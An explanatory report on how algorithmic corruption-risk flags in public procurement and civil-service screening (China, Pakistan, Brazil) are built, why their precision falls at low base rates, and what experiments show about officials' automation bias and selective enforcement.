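# Over-Reliance on Algorithmic Flags in Anti-Corruption Enforcement: Automation Bias and Selective Enforcement

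## Automated flags and the path from flag to sanction

Corruption is the abuse of entrusted power for private gain. It includes an official taking money to steer a contract, but also a mayor hiring a cousin or an inspector overlooking a friend's violation. Bodies such as audit offices (which check how public money is spent), anti-corruption agencies and prosecutors pursue it, and a growing number of them use software that searches public records for warning signs. The software produces risk flags, which mark a contract, firm or person as worth checking for corruption but do not establish guilt. Often a flag means only that a risk score, a number that ranks cases by estimated likelihood of corruption, has passed some threshold.

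### Why corruption is hard to see

Both sides of a bribe gain from it and have reason to keep quiet, so there is seldom a victim who knows enough to complain. The paperwork also tends to look fine. Wang Conghu, who studies public procurement at Renmin University in Beijing, explains the usual methods in an interview, 凤凰网's *AI抓贪官，找陈年旧账里的破绽* (2026). A buyer who has already picked a winner writes that company's qualifications and technical parameters into the tender documents, so anyone may bid but only that company fits. The reward may come three or five years later, or as shares that a relative holds. In one case the article cites, a county deputy party secretary had a nephew pretend to invest 760,000 yuan in a project. The nephew soon got the money back and also collected 2 million yuan in "profit".

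Finding signs of corruption by hand is slow. Wang Conghu says staff took three to five days, and sometimes more than a week, just to gather one project's papers, before anyone had questioned an accountant. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for detecting anti-competitive activities* (2025), a paper for the OECD, the Competition Commission of Pakistan calculated that reading 53,457 tenders in a national archive at five minutes each would take 4,455 hours, or about 2.3 years of work. So agencies mostly waited for complaints, which require someone who knows about the wrongdoing and is willing to report it. Nobody can say what share of corrupt contracts is ever examined, because no count includes the unexamined ones.

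Software removes part of this bottleneck. It can scan all transactions, where auditors used to check only samples, according to the OECD's *Anti-corruption & public integrity*. It can also sort a backlog. In Peru, investigators who used AI to screen reports of suspicious financial transactions doubled the rate of cases they could refer to prosecutors, according to *Artificial intelligence in anti-corruption*, a brief from U4, a Norwegian resource centre. But people still have to investigate each case, and that work has shrunk much less than the reading has.

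### Five steps

A flag has to travel some distance before anyone suffers a penalty. The institutions differ by country, but the path usually has five steps:

1. **Data.** Procurement portals, company registries, tax files and asset declarations supply the records. The bodies that keep them decide what to record and what to share.
2. **Flag.** Software compares the records with a set of rules or a statistical model. The audit office or agency that runs it chooses the rules and the threshold.
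3. **Decision to open a case.** An official at the audit office or anti-corruption agency reads the flag and then opens an inquiry, passes the matter on, or does nothing.
4. **Investigation.** Anti-corruption investigators, police or (in some countries) prosecutors gather evidence such as bank records and testimony. An audit office can examine accounts, but it usually has to hand a suspected crime to a body with stronger powers.
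5. **Sanction.** A prosecutor decides whether to charge, and a court decides whether to convict. Employers and regulators can often impose dismissals, fines or bans on bidding without a criminal trial.

Officials have discretion at each of these steps, meaning they can decide whether and how to act on a case. Discretion matters most at the third step, because a flag that nobody followed up may leave no trace outside the agency, whereas a court has to give reasons for its verdict. U4's brief grants that discretion invites corruption but calls the ambition to remove it altogether ill-conceived, since fair administrative decisions have to fit individual circumstances.

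A case from Jiangshan, a small city in the eastern Chinese province of Zhejiang, shows the whole path from flag to sanction. Chinese state television broadcast it on 14 January 2026. 聯合新聞網's *浙江用AI分析招標資料大數據 抓出工程圍標貪官* reports that the province's anti-corruption body and its development and reform commission had set up a system to monitor public bidding. They loaded past projects into it, including a city lighting scheme. Twenty-six companies had bid on one section of that scheme. The winner had no obvious advantage in credentials or technology, yet its technical score was far above the average.

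The system generated two alerts, one for unfair scoring by the expert evaluators and one for bid rigging. HK01's *科技賦能反腐 公務員在多個招投標項目暗中使詐被AI「精準狙擊」* reports that the alerts went to Jiangshan's own anti-corruption body, which opened an investigation. Investigators found that the winning company's owner had promised 500,000 yuan to Feng Jiang, an official who had worked on the city's construction tenders. Feng approached the person in charge of the tender, who let the evaluators know which bid to prefer, and the two split the money. Feng lost his public post. In November 2025 a court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison and fined him 180,000 yuan.

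The alerts showed only an unusual gap between a company's merits and its scores. Investigators had to identify the bribe, the go-between and the motive themselves.

It is hard to know how typical the case is, because state television chose a success to broadcast. Officials say that investigators confirm more than 70% of alerts from some of Zhejiang's monitoring models, according to *浙江政府首曝用AI查貪官 大數據揪工程標案「動手腳」* (魏, 2026). The province has thousands of models, so a rate for some of them is weak evidence about the rest. A confirmed irregularity is also not necessarily a bribe.

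### What a flag attaches to, and when

The Jiangshan alerts concerned a contract, but once Feng was a suspect, investigators also used the system to review other projects that he and the other suspects had worked on. They found a 2020 purchase of traffic equipment in which Feng had written one supplier's parameters into the tender, for more than 200,000 yuan.

Other systems differ in what they flag. VigIA, which the city of Bogotá uses, flags public contracts. DATACROS, a European system, flags firms by analysing company ownership across 44 countries. MARA, a Brazilian project, gives named civil servants a corruption score based on data on past convictions. Critics object that MARA learned only from people whom the authorities had caught and punished. U4's *Harnessing artificial intelligence (AI) for anti-corruption* reports that this may bias it towards staff of agencies with strong internal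 oversight and away from corruption that nobody has detected.

The harm from a mistake depends on whether the system flags a contract or scores a person. A wrong flag on a contract may take up a few days of an auditor's time and worry the contractor, but a wrong score on a named official can influence how superiors and investigators treat that person for years, possibly without the person knowing that the score exists.

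Timing also matters, because a flag raised before a contract is signed can lead to a quiet correction. In Hefei, a city in Anhui province, a language model built for public bidding has checked about 36,000 tender documents since the start of 2025 and marked 3,264 questionable clauses, according to Xinhua's *Across China* (2026). The buyer can rewrite such a clause before anyone bids. This protects competition and avoids an accusation, but it may never become clear whether the clause was meant to favour a bidder or was just badly drafted.

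Once a contract is signed, the money is committed and attention turns to who was responsible. In Wugang, Hunan province, a model built to detect split projects flagged two contracts for side lanes of the same main road, worth about 3.25 million and 2.77 million yuan. Each was below the 4 million yuan threshold above which construction projects must go to open tender, but together they exceeded it. According to 凤凰网's interview with Wang Conghu, the two contracts shared a location, a funding source and the same kind of work, and three people at the state-owned company behind them, including its chairman, are now under investigation.

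Flags of this later kind can concern conduct from long ago. Most of Feng's offences predated the system that exposed him. *AI介入招投标预警腐败蛛丝马迹，核查定案还需人类顺藤摸瓜* (吕, 2026) reports that Shanghai's monitoring platform has re-checked 12,000 past construction projects since its trial began in late May 2026, and that Anhui has ordered a review of every construction project since 2021. A scan on that scale will probably produce more leads than local investigators can pursue, so the decision to open a case matters more than it did when they waited for complaints.

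### China's guidelines and Pakistan's detector

China plans to use both kinds of flag nationwide. On 10 February 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main economic planning body, and seven other agencies issued guidelines on AI in public bidding. The guidelines list 20 uses in six stages, from drafting the tender to supervision afterwards. Selected provinces and cities are to start on the main uses in 2026, and the rest of the country is to follow by the end of 2027 (Zhu, 2026, *China Vows to Use AI in Public Bidding to Boost Fairness*).

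How much authority the software should have is less clear. The wording on enforcement is modest. In the translation carried by NDTV's *China Enlists AI To Sniff Out Corruption In Public Bidding*, systems should look for clues to bid rigging and "provide a reference" for the authorities that enforce discipline and law. On bid evaluation, Zhu quotes a commission spokesperson who had earlier described the aim as "AI-led review with human assistance". Zhejiang's water authority describes nearly the reverse for its own evaluation software, saying that the AI assists and the experts decide.

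Pakistan is at an earlier stage. Its Competition Commission polices cartels rather than corrupt officials, so its Bid-Rigging Detection System looks for collusion between companies, which may or may not involve somebody inside government. In October 2026 the commission's chairman, Farid Ahmad Tarar, said the system was still in the pre-deployment phase. Arab News' *Pakistan to deploy AI against bid rigging to promote competition, transparency* quotes his promise that staff will independently verify every alert. In UA.News' *Pakistan creates AI system to detect collusion in public tenders*, he adds that a signal will only be grounds for an investigation and that each case will need its own evidence and legal assessment. No one has yet used the system on live tenders, so there is no record of practice to check these commitments against.

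The commission's 2025 paper does describe its earlier screening. Software downloaded more than 35,000 tender evaluations, processed them in hours, and applied fixed rules to tenders above 50 million rupees. The rules flagged identical prices, bids that differed by an exact percentage, firms that took turns winning, and winners who subcontracted to a losing bidder. Staff compiled the results into intelligence reports and chose five or six leads to send to the department that investigates cartels.

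The amount of proof a lead needs also depends on which agency pursues it. The commission has agreed to share information with the National Accountability Bureau, Pakistan's anti-corruption agency. According to Pakistan Observer's *NAB joins hands with CCP to check bid rigging, collusive tendering*, the commission's chairman at the time, Kabir Ahmed Sidhu, noted that accountability law requires the criminal standard of proof, while competition law uses the lower civil standard. The same suspicious pattern might therefore help get a company fined but fall well short of what is needed to convict the official who helped it.

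### Too much trust, or selective use

Officials may believe automated flags too readily. Automation bias means giving an automated output more weight than the evidence warrants, which includes ignoring contrary signs or failing to look for them. 吕's article warns that investigators who take an alert as fact may prejudge the case. Requiring humans to decide does not remove this risk, because they may have reasons to agree with the flag.

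Zhejiang's software for evaluating bids on water projects is a useful example, although it concerns awarding contracts rather than pursuing corruption. By law the experts set the marks, but officials review the session afterwards, and large departures from the AI's reference can count in the supervision and credit records. *AI评标，如何守住裁量边界* (吉, 2026) reports that in one pilot the average gap between experts and AI was 5.1%, more than 75% smaller than before. The experts may have become more careful, as the water authority believes, but they may also have learned that disagreeing with the AI causes them trouble. An engineer in the same article cautions that the AI may undervalue an innovative design that lies outside its historical data, so experts who agree with it are not necessarily right. The same two explanations could apply in Hefei, where Xinhua reports that reviewing experts unanimously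 adopted the model's output in 91.17% of 657 projects.

Officials may also use flags only when it suits them. Selective enforcement means treating like cases differently for reasons unrelated to the offence, such as party or personal ties. Political favouritism is the form that spares allies of those in power or pursues their opponents. Software does not obviously prevent this. U4's brief argues that no anti-corruption technology will succeed if the people who deploy it also benefit from corruption, and that AI systems can be adjusted to favour a particular group.

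Environmental enforcement in Brazil may be an example of ignored signals. Satellites can now map forest clearing in detail, yet federal agencies responded to fewer than 1% of incidents during the 2019 to 2022 presidential term, according to the same brief. The low response rate could reflect unwillingness or a shortage of staff. The brief also reports that deforestation rose by a further 8% to 10% in election years when a sitting mayor was running again, which looks more like leniency in exchange for votes.

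Excessive trust in automated alerts and selective use of them can exist in the same agency. An investigator may treat every assigned alert as near-proof while a director decides which alerts to assign. The investigator's trust in the software then makes the director's choices harder to challenge, because each case that goes forward appears to have started with the software.

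## How a corruption flag is produced and what it can show

Whether an investigator trusts flags too much depends on how often the flags are right, which depends on how the software produces them. Some systems apply rules that an auditor could apply by hand. Others calculate a score from past cases, so someone first had to decide which of those cases were corrupt.

### Rules and indices

A rule-based indicator is a yes-or-no check, such as whether only one company bid, whether the tender was open for just a few days, or whether the price fell slightly below the value at which the law requires open competition. A yes to any of these can be a sign of corruption. A lone bid may mean that the buyer wrote the specification around one firm, and a very short deadline helps a company that was tipped off. A price just under the limit may mean that the buyer split a larger purchase, as is suspected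 in the Wugang road case.

There are also explanations that don't involve corruption. Perhaps only one firm makes the part, a flood has made the work urgent, or an official who took no bribe wanted to avoid months of paperwork. Payments made after the award are no easier to interpret. Christodoulides (2026), in *The payment heterogeneity index*, notes that split or clustered amounts can be attempts to avoid controls, but that fixed fees, regular billing and a public body's habit of paying in batches produce similar patterns.

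Since one indicator is weak evidence, agencies can combine several into an index, most easily by averaging them. A contract with one bidder and a short deadline but an unremarkable price would score two out of three, or 0.67. Choosing equal weights makes a short deadline count as much as a single bid, and different weights would put different contracts at the top of the auditors' list.

People do not always debate these choices. For *Unfairness in AI Anti-Corruption Tools*, Odilla (2024) interviewed staff who had built such tools, including some at the Controladoria-Geral da União (CGU), Brazil's comptroller's office, which audits federal spending and punishes civil servants for misconduct. One interviewee recalled a meeting about audit priorities where somebody wanted to give a variable more weight. Asked why, the person answered, "Because my boss said so", and nobody objected.

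Principal component analysis can set the weights instead, by finding the weighted combination that captures as much as possible of the variation in a set of measures. *Measuring Corruption from Text Data* (Muço, 2025) applies it to CGU's published audits of Brazilian municipalities. The index combines counts of each audit report's irregularities, severe irregularities, pages, lines and images. A dictionary of terms such as "ghost firm" separates severe irregularities from minor ones. The five weights were fairly even, between 0.37 and 0.48, and the index captured about 80% of the variation in the measures.

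This removes the boss from the weighting, but it is still unclear what the index measures. Three of its five components measure only the size of the report, and a long report may come from a corrupt municipality or from a thorough audit team. Muço argues that the index is not just a proxy for length because the weights are even. Muço also compares municipalities within the same state, which should remove some differences between teams, but two teams in one state can still differ in how much they write.

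An index can also multiply its parts, as Christodoulides does with four measures of how unusual a supplier's payments look, including how lopsided the amounts are and how far apart they cluster. The highest scores therefore tend to go to suppliers that are odd in several ways at once. In six months of payments by the City of York Council in England, the index flagged about a dozen of the 119 suppliers with at least 50 payments each. It left out nearly 1,800 others because they had too few payments for reliable statistics, so a company with one large crooked contract would never appear on the list. The human reviewers had no confirmed cases of fraud to compare against and could only judge whether the flagged suppliers were plausible leads.

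### From past cases to a score

Rules and indices need someone to decide in advance which patterns are suspicious, while a learned score takes its weights from past cases. MARA, the Brazilian system for scoring civil servants, is a useful example because its developer, a CGU employee, documented it in a master's dissertation, *Modelos Preditivos para Avaliação de Risco de Corrupção de Servidores Públicos Federais* (Carvalho, 2015). The federal personnel register held about 1.3 million people, including pensioners, but CGU's small intelligence unit often looked only at those whom a complaint or a police operation had already exposed.

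Producing a flag starts with labelling past cases as corrupt or not. MARA's corrupt cases were administrative punishments, not court verdicts, though critics describe it as trained on convictions. Carvalho took CGU's register of civil servants expelled since 2003 and kept the 5,170 whose expulsion rested on Brazil's law on administrative improbity. That law covers illicit enrichment, causing loss to the treasury and violating the principles of public administration, so the label is wider than bribery. For comparison, Carvalho drew a large random sample of other civil servants and removed anyone on the expulsion register, which left 285,620 after cleaning. All of these counted as not corrupt, including, according to Odilla, people whom the government had suspended or fined.

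The next step is to choose the features, which are the facts about each person that the model may use. Carvalho started with 968, drawn from records of salaries, posts, audits, disciplinary cases, company ownership and party membership. The developers left out sex, age and education. Carvalho discarded features that hardly varied or that duplicated one another, added combinations of the rest, and then fitted the model 5,000 times to different random samples. The final model uses the 32 features that appeared in more than half of these models.

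The model itself is a logistic regression. It adds up the features, each multiplied by a weight, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

risk score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₃₂x₃₂))

Here each x is a feature, each b is its weight, and a is a constant. For most features in MARA, x is 1 if a statement about the person is true and 0 if it is not. Training adjusts the weights until people labeled "corrupt" tend to get high scores and the others low ones.

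Some of the weights make obvious sense. Officials scored higher if the federal audit court had judged their accounts irregular or if they belonged to a political party, and lower if they had spent more than 28 years in the same post. Other weights look like accidents of the data. Civil servants on loan from the public health service scored higher if their top salary was no more than about 8,800 reais a month, and Carvalho thought such very specific patterns probably reflected the particular data used. The official with the highest score in the test data, about 99%, fit this pattern.

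Past discipline strongly affects the score. Having no formal warning on file lowers the total by 10.9, which divides the odds of the "corrupt" label by about 53,000, all else equal. A weight that large usually means that nearly everyone with a warning in the training samples was in the expelled group. For people with a warning, the score adds little to what the personnel file already showed. A suspension is also one of the strongest reasons for a high score, even though someone whose only punishment was a suspension counted as not corrupt during training.

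CGU's specialists looked at the highest and lowest scorers in the test data and agreed that the results made sense. This is weak support because the same specialists had helped choose the features.

The last step is to set the threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer flags, usually with a larger share correct, but misses more corrupt cases. Statistical methods can't determine how many wrongly suspected people are acceptable for each additional offender detected.

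### The contract-risk model

A second CGU employee built a similar tool for contracts. In 2015 the federal government ran 167,184 tenders, and about 1,200 CGU staff worked directly on audits, so checking every tender would have meant about 140 per person. Sales (2016), in *Proposta de modelo de classificação do risco de contratos públicos*, used logistic regression to give one score to suppliers and another to contracts. A further step re-ranked the contracts that scored above 0.8, also accounting for the practical side of inspecting them.

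The label for suppliers was a past sanction that barred the company from bidding. Odilla reports that 723 companies fell into the high-risk group and 41,287 into the low-risk group. The features included the number of employees, links to politicians and success in winning tenders. Sales wanted to predict trouble with contracts in general, from poor management to fraud. A high score may therefore mean only that a company resembles others that failed to do the work.

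Developers usually report three figures for tools like these. Sensitivity is the share of corrupt cases that the system flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are corrupt. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the system classifies correctly. For MARA, Carvalho reports a sensitivity of about 85%, a precision of 81% and an accuracy of 83%. The results on data held back for a final test were at most about one percentage point higher. For the contract-risk model, Odilla reports 95.9%, 79.4% and 85.5%, in the same order.

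These figures date from the tools' design, and current use of the tools is undocumented. Odilla found no information on whether CGU staff still used MARA or whether anyone had adjusted the contract-risk model after other researchers criticised it. Some CGU employees had not heard of MARA, some worried that it was running covertly, and others said that legal restrictions had kept it from daily use. The method has had successors, including *Modelos Preditivos para Avaliação de Risco de Corrupção de Servidores Públicos* (Vasconcelos, 2021), which took up the same task for civil servants of Brazil's Federal District.

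### The model learns who was caught

In all the figures above, "corrupt" means expelled or sanctioned. The critics' objection that MARA learned only from people the authorities had caught is an example of a wider problem called selective labels, in which the training data record outcomes only for cases that someone chose to investigate. A corrupt civil servant could enter MARA's data as corrupt only if somebody noticed the corruption, an agency opened a case, and the case ended in expulsion.

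The chance that misconduct leads to expulsion varies across the Brazilian civil service. Civil servants investigate their own colleagues in disciplinary cases, and Odilla's earlier research found that many disliked the role and protected themselves. Punishment rates also differed greatly between agencies. MARA's first version concentrated on certain units, including the social security institute, which punishes many of its staff. The institute's front-line employees are also highly exposed to corruption, so its high punishment rate could reflect more corruption or stricter discipline, and the labels cannot distinguish between the two. If the agency then uses flags to decide whom to investigate, the resulting cases can reinforce the skew.

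A test on held-back data will not expose this problem, because those data carry the same labels. Suppose clerks who sell benefits usually get caught and senior officials who steer contracts through relatives usually do not. A model could recognise nearly every corrupt clerk and miss nearly every corrupt senior official, and its reported sensitivity would still be high.

Carvalho acknowledges that the "not corrupt" group is of unknown corruptibility, since nobody can certify that a person is honest, and expects some of the model's flags in that group to be correct. So when the test counts someone as wrongly flagged, that person may be innocent or an offender whom nobody has caught. Carvalho hoped to reduce the influence of hidden offenders by drawing many samples from the group. Averaging over samples makes the weights more stable, but every random sample contains, on average, the same share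 of hidden offenders, so the mislabelling remains.

Random audits provide better labels, because they reach places that nobody suspected. From April 2003, CGU used the national lottery's machinery to pick municipalities for audit, excluding those with more than 500,000 people. Auditors spent several days examining how each one had used federal money. *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anti-Corruption Policy* takes its labels from audit data for Brazilian municipalities and uses local budget figures as features.

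Even then, someone has to read the audit report and decide which acts in it were corrupt. Muço compares the counts of corrupt acts that two research teams made from these reports, first Ferraz and Finan and later Timmons and Garfias. The later team was trying to approximate the earlier team's method, but their counts matched exactly in only 34 municipalities and differed by at most one act in 99. The earlier team found an average of 1.9 corrupt acts per municipality across 462 municipalities, and the later team found 3.8 across 364. Part of that gap may come from the different sets of municipalities, but Muço also describes the earlier team as more conservative.

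CGU's own auditors recorded an average of about 25 severe irregularities per municipality in later audit rounds. Their count differs from the academic teams' counts because they grade severity by how much money the government might lose, whereas the academic teams looked at the nature of the act and whether it was criminal. CGU's standard therefore treats an expensive mistake as severe but may leave out a small bribe.

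Muço's automated index matches the human counts best where the humans agree. It explains about 73% of the variation among the 34 municipalities where the two teams' counts were identical, but only 38% and 49% in the teams' full sets. The 73% probably overstates how well the index matches the human counts, because the calculation also fits a separate level for each state, and Brazil has 26 states, which is a lot to fit to 34 observations. The lower figures are a better guide to how the index would do on an ordinary report, where careful readers might disagree.

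### Rare corruption and false flags

Suppose now that all the labels are right. MARA's precision of 81% still does not mean that 81% of the officials it flagged in the civil service would be corrupt. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all cases screened that are in fact corrupt. It also depends on specificity, the share of cases free of corruption that the system leaves unflagged:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

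The top of the fraction counts the corrupt cases that get a flag. The bottom counts everything that gets a flag, rightly or wrongly.

For the final test, Carvalho set aside a tenth of the expelled civil servants and an equal number of the others, so the base rate in the test was 50%. Balancing the groups is common practice when one is much smaller, since otherwise a model could look accurate by labeling everyone honest. With a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of about 80%, the formula gives 0.425 ÷ (0.425 + 0.10), or 81%. Accuracy in a balanced test is the average of sensitivity and specificity, or about 83%. The reported figures are therefore consistent with each other, but they describe a population in which half the officials are corrupt.

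In a group of 100,000 officials of whom 1% are corrupt, the model would flag 850 of the 1,000 corrupt officials and 19,800 (20%) of the 99,000 innocent ones. About 4% of the 20,650 flags would be correct. The 1% is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real share. The table shows how the percentage of correct flags changes with the base rate when sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

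| Share of officials who are corrupt | Corrupt officials flagged | Innocent officials flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42,500 | 10,000 | 81% |
| 10% | 8,500 | 18,000 | 32% |
| 1% | 850 | 19,800 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 85 | 19,980 | 0.4% |

The contract-risk model has the same problem. Its three published figures are also consistent with a test on equal numbers of sanctioned and other companies, with a specificity of about 75%. Applied to all 42,010 suppliers in the original data, a model with those figures would flag about 693 of the 723 sanctioned companies and about 10,300 of the others. Its precision in finding sanctioned companies would be about 6%, and sanctioned companies are not necessarily corrupt.

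The scores need the same correction. Carvalho trained MARA on balanced samples, so a score of 80% means an 80% chance of the "corrupt" label in a group where half the people have that label. If the real share is 1%, a score of 80% corresponds to a chance of about 4%, and the official who scored 99% would be roughly as likely to be innocent as corrupt. An investigator who sees "99%" beside a name is unlikely to make that adjustment unaided.

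These calculations assume the test results are correct. Some officials whom the test counted as wrongly flagged may have been guilty, which would make the real precision higher. But sensitivity could be far below 85% for people who are good at hiding what they do, which would make precision lower. The only way to find out is to investigate a sample of flagged cases, and ideally some unflagged ones.

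Checks of that kind are rare and small. Odilla describes one from Laranjômetro, a Brazilian tool built in 2020 to find women whom parties had registered as candidates only to fill a gender quota or to obtain campaign money. Reporters received a list of 50 names, contacted 20 of the women, and confirmed three as sham candidates. There is no information on the other 17, so at least 15% of the women contacted were sham candidates.

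Flags with a precision of 4% can still help auditors choose whom to check. In the illustration, an auditor picking officials at random would find one corrupt person in every hundred, while an auditor working from the flags would find about four. That is a real gain if the first check takes ten minutes and the person never notices it, but such a flag would be a very poor basis for blocking a promotion. A system with MARA's sensitivity would need a specificity above 99% for half of its flags to be correct at a base rate of 1%. It would have to wrongly flag fewer than one innocent official in a hundred, whereas MARA wrongly flagged about one in five.

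### A reason to look

A good flag can give an auditor reason to review one file before another and suggest what to ask. If the flag came from a short deadline, the auditor can ask who set the deadline and whether that person had contact with the winner beforehand. A learned score is less helpful here, because it combines 32 weighted features and gives the auditor no obvious place to start unless the software also shows which features raised it.

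Neither kind of flag can prove a bribe or corrupt intent. Investigators have to establish those from other evidence, as they did in Jiangshan. Christodoulides therefore presents the payment index as a way to rank suppliers for human review and does not infer wrongdoing or intent from it.

CGU seems to have treated MARA in much the same way at first. Someone involved in its creation told Odilla that a high score did not lead to a disciplinary case. In an audit or special operation, staff checked whether the person might be connected to the organisation under investigation, and only then asked for the person's declaration of assets. Very few people could see the scores. Staff discussed them with whoever had requested the check but kept them out of written reports because they knew readers might misunderstand what the tool was for.

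## Why officials defer to flags

CGU's staff had reason to fear that readers would misunderstand MARA's scores. If 4% of flags are correct, an investigator who treats every flag as near-proof will be wrong about 24 of every 25 people flagged. It is less clear whether officials treat flags that way. There seems to be no experiment on corruption investigators, so the evidence has to come from studies of pilots, doctors, bail judges, welfare caseworkers, and Dutch civil servants deciding which hypothetical teacher to dismiss.

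### Wrong flags and missing flags

In a review of earlier research, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that people can make when they rely too much on an automated aid. They make an error of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem that the aid did not flag. An auditor would make an error of commission by opening a case against an honest supplier because the software flagged an odd price that the file already explains. The auditor would make an error of omission by passing over a rigged contract, despite a complaint about it, because the software showed nothing.

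Errors of commission tend to come to light because the supplier protests or the case collapses. Errors of omission produce no case to protest, but they may do more damage in corruption work. Even at MARA's reported sensitivity, 150 of every 1,000 corrupt officials would not be flagged, and the number could be much higher among people who hide their conduct well. An auditor with little time is right to start with the flagged files, and this becomes bias only when the auditor disregards a tip-off or a strange invoice because there was no alert.

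Researchers also measure excessive trust in different ways. Some test whether wrong advice makes people do worse than they would have done alone. Others test whether people follow a machine more readily than a human expert who gives the same advice. Someone who believed every adviser blindly would look biased on the first measure but not on the second. Several of the apparent contradictions in this field come from that difference.

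### Why people trust the machine

The idea of automation bias grew out of research on aviation and other heavily automated work. In laboratory studies around 2000, psychologists including Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave people an automated aid that disagreed with other indicators, and participants often believed the aid. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, take two explanations from this work. People may believe the machine is superior to them, or they may want to avoid the effort of finding and weighing other information.

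Effort is the better-supported explanation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which covered aviation, medicine and the military and traced automation bias to limited attention. People skip their own checks most often when they have many other things to think about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes a preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias.

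Belief in the machine's superiority is harder to classify as a bias, because in a cockpit the belief is usually correct. Pilots and doctors have long worked with reliable aids. Few auditors have similar experience with corruption scores, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that this unfamiliarity may make officials more sceptical than pilots. If so, officials could defer more as they get used to the software, whether or not it is accurate.

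A third proposed cause is a weaker sense of responsibility. In 2006 Cummings, an engineer who studies automation, described a "moral buffer" in which operators feel that the system is in charge and so feel less answerable for what happens. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc reasoned that this could also free officials to act on prejudice, since a number seems neutral, but their experiments did not support this. The moral buffer among officials is so far largely a hypothesis.

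### Why offices reward agreement

A sensible auditor might follow flags without believing in them, because wrongly dismissing a flag can bring more blame than wrongly pursuing one. Suppose an auditor dismisses a flag on a hospital contract, and two years later a newspaper reveals a bribe. The system's log still shows the flag with the auditor's name beside it. If the auditor had pursued the flag and found nothing, they would have spent a few weeks on the work and irritated a supplier.

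The best evidence for this comes from American courts, where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. Kentucky uses a points system to sort defendants into low, moderate and high risk. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used the fact that judges received an explicit recommendation in only some cases to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction behind it. A recommendation to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that judges who release someone on the algorithm's advice bear less of the blame if the release goes wrong. The data are consistent with this explanation but do not record whether judges feared blame.

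Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. The extra deference brought little change in misconduct by defendants awaiting trial. A visible mistake was more damaging to the judges before the vote, and their trust in the algorithm is unlikely to have risen and fallen with each election.

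In corruption cases, how much blame an official risks may depend on who is flagged. Acting on a mistaken flag against a small supplier has few consequences for the official, but acting on one against a minister's business partner could end the official's career. Fear of blame might therefore lead officials to defer to flags unless the target is powerful, and then to be very cautious. No study has tested this.

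Performance targets can also distort how officials respond to an algorithm's predictions. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, studied 86 caseworkers at employment offices in the Swiss canton of Fribourg. An algorithm predicted how long each of 3,183 job seekers would stay unemployed, and the caseworkers saw the predictions for a random half of them. The canton wanted caseworkers to help people at risk of long unemployment, but they put more effort into people who were predicted to be unemployed only briefly. Those people became more likely to get a second meeting within a month and left unemployment sooner.

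Arni and Körtner attribute this to monitoring by supervisors, who follow each office's results and discuss them with staff. If a job seeker with a poor outlook stays unemployed, the caseworker can blame the circumstances, but that excuse is weaker when the system has predicted a quick return to work. The caseworkers hadn't favoured people they themselves expected to find work quickly, which counts against the simpler theory that they prefer easy cases. The blame explanation is a model that fits the results, but the experiment did not vary how closely supervisors watched.

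A corruption flag in a case file could protect an official who follows it, as the recommendation did for judges in Kentucky, and take away an excuse, as the prediction did in Fribourg. An agency that judges its staff by the share of flags they confirm may get a lot of confirmed paperwork violations. Laboratory findings on attention give good reason to expect overstretched auditors to defer more, but nobody appears to have compared busy and idle audit teams.

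### The Dutch teacher experiments

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc designed one of the few direct tests of automation bias in public administration. They based the scenario on the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job over a low algorithmic score despite a good record. In February 2020 they asked 605 Dutch citizens to imagine sitting on the board of a high school that could keep only two of three new teachers after a trial period. Ordinary citizens are a reasonable choice because Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers.

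For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. About half read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest read that human consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95% accurate. The three scores were 4, 6 and 8, and the teacher with the 4 never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose between the score and the evaluation.

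When the score came from an algorithm, 11.5% of people dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher, compared with 11.9% when it came from human experts. Automation bias would have made the first figure higher than the second. In both groups, about four in five people dismissed the teacher with the worst evaluation.

The second study, in March 2020, repeated the task with 904 other citizens and also tested for selective adherence, which means following algorithmic advice when it fits one's prior view of the person judged and discounting it otherwise. Some participants saw a typical Dutch surname for the lowest-scoring teacher, while others saw El Amrani, a common name among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, who are often stereotyped negatively. The third study, in February 2021, gave the same task to 1,345 civil servants from ministries, municipalities, the police and other bodies.

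| Share who dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher | Study 1: citizens | Study 2: citizens | Study 3: civil servants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from an algorithm | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Score from human experts | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Teacher with a Dutch name* | – | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Teacher with a Moroccan name* | – | 12.3% | 5.0% |

*Participants of Dutch descent only, with both sources of advice combined.

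The two citizen samples together show no sign of automation bias, with 11.1% of participants following the algorithm and 10.5% following the experts. Taking 10.5% as the baseline, the margin of error means the true figure for the algorithm could be anywhere from about 8% to 15%, so a modest bias could have gone unnoticed, but a large one is unlikely, at least in this task.

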